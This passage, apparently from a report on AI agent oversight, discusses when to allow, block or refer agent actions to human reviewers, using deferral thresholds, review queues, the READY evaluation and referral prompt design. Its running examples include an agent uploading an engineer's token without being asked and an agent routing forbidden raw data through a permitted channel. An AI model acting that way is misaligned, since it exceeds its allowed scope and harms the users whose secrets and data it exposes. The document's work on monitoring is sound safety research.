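The upper threshold falls most because blocking prevents every harm and a fallible reviewer doesn't. At *p* = 30%, a reviewer who misses one harm in ten adds an expected loss of 3 to the cost of the review, while blocking costs only 1.4. Referral is never the best choice unless

$$s > \frac{r(M+B)}{MB}$$

which is 51% with these costs. If people reviewed referred cases as poorly as the testers reviewed routine prompts, the developer should never refer anything. It would be cheaper to allow actions with *p* below about 2% and block the rest.

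When reviewers are fallible, more serious harms also give a developer reason to block more actions, which was not true with a perfect reviewer. If a reviewer catches 90%, raising *M* from 100 to 1,000 lowers the upper threshold from 8.3% to about 1%, so many actions that used to go to review should be blocked instead.

For the token upload, the four lists of candidate rules gave values of *p* between 43% and 72%, all far above 8.3%. Unless reviewers are nearly perfect, the agent should not upload the token after only one quick approval. The developer can block this upload and separately ask a security officer to decide the policy.

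### Referring the cases that people judge better

A single value of *s* is still too simple, because reviewers judge some cases better than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* that a fixed penalty for each referral is correct in the special case where the reviewer has the same loss on every case. They proposed learning to defer, in which a system also learns from the reviewer's past decisions and refers the cases that the reviewer is likely to judge better than it would.

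A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, might be unreliable on tumours without pigment. A system that deferred based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors count equally. The system should defer case *x* when

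$$P(\text{reviewer is right} \mid x) \ge \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

The right side is the classifier's probability for its most likely label. A developer can also include the cost of the review, which makes referral less likely.

Suppose an automated reviewer is 60% sure that a dense one-line command is safe, and people judge such commands correctly 55% of the time. In a second case, it is 85% sure that an engineer agreed to an upload, and the engineer would answer correctly 99% of the time. A rule that refers a case only when the person is more likely to be right would leave the first to the reviewer and refer the second. A rule that refers every case below 80% confidence would do the opposite.

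To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an additional label, which counts as correct whenever the reviewer's recorded decision was correct. They train the classifier and the referral rule together. This helps when the classifier is too simple to handle every case, because it can concentrate on the cases that reviewers get wrong.

A deferral rule that counts all errors equally is unsuitable for rare harms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so the rule would send that reviewer almost every case. Mozannar and Sontag's framework avoids this problem by letting developers weight some errors more heavily, but the system then needs enough records of how reviewers handled dangerous actions. Inserted test cases can supply some of these records.

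The developer can also train the reviewer. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, gave crowd workers selected examples of where an AI system answered questions well or badly. About half of the workers learned to recognise where the system went wrong, and their performance improved. Because the rest didn't learn this, a developer should check which reviewers have learned it before relying on the training.

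### Limited capacity and growing queues

Review also gets slower as cases pile up. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. They criticise the common practice of sending a post to review when its score falls between two fixed thresholds, because the number of posts and available reviewers keeps changing. Reviewers have time to check other posts the system might have misjudged when few doubtful ones arrive, but each additional post delays the rest when many do.

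*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for experts. The system should defer a case when the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the cost of the review plus the extra waiting the case will cause. The threshold for deferring therefore depends on the length of the queue.

The effect is easy to see in the running example. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harms and each case already waiting adds 0.1 to the cost of a new review:

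| Cases waiting | *r* | Refer when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1% and 8.3% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7% and 4.2% |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.9% and 2.5% |
| 8 | 1.8 | never |

As the review queue grows, the system should block more of the riskier actions and allow more of the less risky ones. A developer who finds it unacceptable to allow more actions needs more reviewers or a less disruptive way to make the agent wait.

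How a case is handled while it awaits review can matter more than the eventual decision. Meta's cross-check programme required additional human review before the company removed posts by selected users, including business partners and government leaders. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that posts already identified as breaking the rules stayed up during this review. Decisions took more than five days on average, and the programme had a backlog because it could receive more posts than Meta could review, so the posts remained visible when they were spreading fastest. Meta also didn't show the Board that it tracked whether the extra review made decisions more accurate.

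Meta referred doubtful cases with a permissive default, leaving the content up while it awaited review. The Oversight Board advised Meta to hide severe content during the review and to match its review capacity to the amount of content. Meta later cleared the backlog, and the time to resolve 90% of cases fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, according to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. Long queues are not inevitable, but a developer should choose the default on the assumption that they will sometimes occur. If review takes five days, holding the token upload until then might annoy the engineer, but letting it run in the meantime would make the review almost pointless.

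### Testing the whole path

The result depends on the agent, the referral rule and the reviewer, so it makes sense to evaluate them together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. An organisation first sets a target for how often work must be correct. READY then searches for the cheapest review policy that reaches the target on one set of cases, fixes that policy, and tests it on cases not used to choose it.

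In the simplest version, the agent finishes its work and the system accepts the result or sends it to a person. If *c* is the share of results accepted without review, *a* the success rate among those, and *a*ₕ the success rate among reviewed cases, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6%. This difference arises because the systems differ in how well their stated confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. A developer who compared accuracy alone would have missed the difference in the amount of review needed.

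READY can use either a measured or an assumed success rate for human reviewers. If the rate is assumed, the method calculates the lowest rate at which the policy still qualifies. Suppose the system accepts 70% of results without review and 80% of those are correct. To reach 76% overall, reviewers must get at least two thirds of the remaining cases right, before allowing for sampling error. Whether reviewers meet that minimum can be checked, and the check should use referred cases because they are likely to be harder than average.

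An overall success rate is not enough for a safety reviewer because it counts a failed job and a leaked token equally. READY allows a separate limit on serious losses. For an agent, the developer should at least measure the share of harmful actions that get past both the classifier and the reviewer.

### What a referral should show

Reviewers can't judge an action well without the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

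*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improving prompts can help. In one example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

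The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each person judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones. The last column applies the earlier costs to the results, now including the harmless requests that people rejected:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Median time | Refer when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | never |
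| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | never |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.8% and 2.2% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.7% and 2.8% |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of organising it is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two rows runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also rejected slightly more harmless requests as they learned more. Even with the best prompt, referral was worthwhile only in a narrow range. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and reviewers who see unsafe requests less often might miss more of them.

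The best prompt quoted the user's original restriction, gave the exact action from a trusted record, stated the action's combined effect in one place and linked that statement to the evidence. The trusted record matters because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also describe it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring system marks missing evidence as unknown rather than as a violation or a sign of safety. The monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer can't see a consequence that it has missed.

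For the token upload, a referral could contain:

- **Action:** copy the engineer's GitHub token to the internal cluster.
- **Request:** the engineer asked the agent to run the tests and didn't mention the token.
- **Effect:** everyone who can read files on the cluster could use the token.
- **Reversibility:** the engineer can cancel the token, but can't undo anything done with it before then.
- **Open question:** does moving a secret within the organisation require the engineer's permission?

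*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, since actions of the same type may differ greatly in how reversible they are.

A referral to a human reviewer should probably leave out the classifier's own verdict, at least until the reviewer has answered. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to find animals in photographs that an AI system had been unsure about. People did best when they knew that the system had deferred but didn't see its prediction. This makes sense because a system defers when its prediction is unreliable.

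However, telling people that the model has deferred can make some errors more common. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw wrong AI predictions. Hiding those predictions and showing the message "the model defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI.

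One possible explanation is that the clinicians took the missing prediction as a weak sign that nothing was wrong. If so, instructions didn't prevent this, because every clinician in this group had first confirmed that a deferral could mean either that something was wrong or that nothing was. A security officer might likewise read "no verdict" as "probably fine". The referral should therefore state the specific danger, and the developer should test whether the wording changes how many harms reviewers miss.

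### What the reviewer should send back

A bare "approve" or "reject" does not include the reason for the decision. The reviewer should also name the feature that decided the case, as in the reason model of precedent, so that it can be used to identify which later cases the ruling covers.

The system can also check the reviewer's stated reason against the record. If a reviewer approves the upload because the engineer asked for it, but the record contains no such request, the system can hold the upload and point out the conflict. The reviewer should also say whether the approval covers only this upload or later ones too. Some coding agents already distinguish a single approval from permission for a whole session, and the system shouldn't infer session-wide permission from a single approval.

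Reviewers also need a way to decline to give a verdict. In the medical audits that Chatrath and colleagues used, an agent could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". A security officer could similarly record whether a case needs a missing fact or a policy decision.

This matters most when people agree on the facts but disagree about what a term such as "internal" or "authorised" means. Suppose 60% of an organisation's officers would call the token upload unsafe and 40% would call it safe. If each upload goes to one randomly chosen officer, two identical uploads will get different answers 48% of the time. A majority vote of three officers makes the answers more consistent, but it still permits the upload 35% of the time. Adding officers can correct careless mistakes, but it can't establish what the policy should be.

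Comparing the officers' reasons helps separate the two problems. If one officer thinks the engineer consented and the other doesn't, the record may settle it. If they agree there was no consent but disagree about whether the cluster counts as internal, the question should go to the policy owner.

An agreed term can shift in meaning over time. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began including milder cases in it. When people got immediate feedback, the shift went the other way. An officer who rarely sees an exposed password might gradually start treating harmless settings as secrets. Developers can detect this by occasionally resubmitting old cases whose answers are settled.

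### When rulings become labels

Each ruling can serve as a new labelled example, which spreads the effort of the review over later cases but also repeats any mistake in them. If *p* is 43% for the token upload, blocking loses 1.14 on average each time, while a ruling that wrongly permits the upload loses 100 each time. The reviewer therefore has to catch more than 97% of harms before a reusable ruling is better than blocking, however many uploads the ruling covers.

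A recurring case justifies a more careful review. If ten uploads depend on the ruling, a thorough review that costs 5 and catches 99% of harms brings the average cost to 0.93 per upload, which is less than the cost of blocking. A quick review that costs 1 and catches 90% would average 4.4. A developer should therefore let a quick approval settle only the current case, and require a second opinion or the policy owner's agreement before turning it into a rule.

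The new labels also come only from cases that someone reviewed, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If the system allows an action without review, it normally never gets a label showing whether the action was safe, so a mistaken risk estimate can last indefinitely. For example, if 5% of a certain kind of upload are harmful, there is an 86% chance that the first three reviews will all find nothing wrong. A system that then estimates the risk at zero will stop referring such uploads for review and receive no labels that could correct the estimate.

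Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. With few reviews, the estimate stays low and the system keeps deferring. The estimate rises as correct answers accumulate, and the rule still takes the queue into account. Their guarantees assume the experts are always right, so wrong rulings could still make the system too confident.

Lykouris and Weng go further and send some posts to review only because the label would be useful. Their system gives these posts priority but allows only one in the queue at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. Reviewing kinds of action that have few labels or could do serious damage is more efficient than checking allowed actions at random. In the earlier example, auto mode allowed about 99,500 of 100,000 actions, including 17 dangerous ones. A random check of 1% of the allowed actions would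 take almost 1,000 reviews and find 0.17 dangerous actions on average.

When training the next classifier, the developer must still correct for how actions were selected for review. If half of one kind of action went to review but only 1% of another, each label should count twice in the first group and 100 times in the second. Otherwise, the classifier will learn from data in which dangerous actions are far more common than in ordinary work. Weighting can't correct for actions that had no chance of being reviewed, so reviewers need to check every kind of action the system allows at least occasionally.
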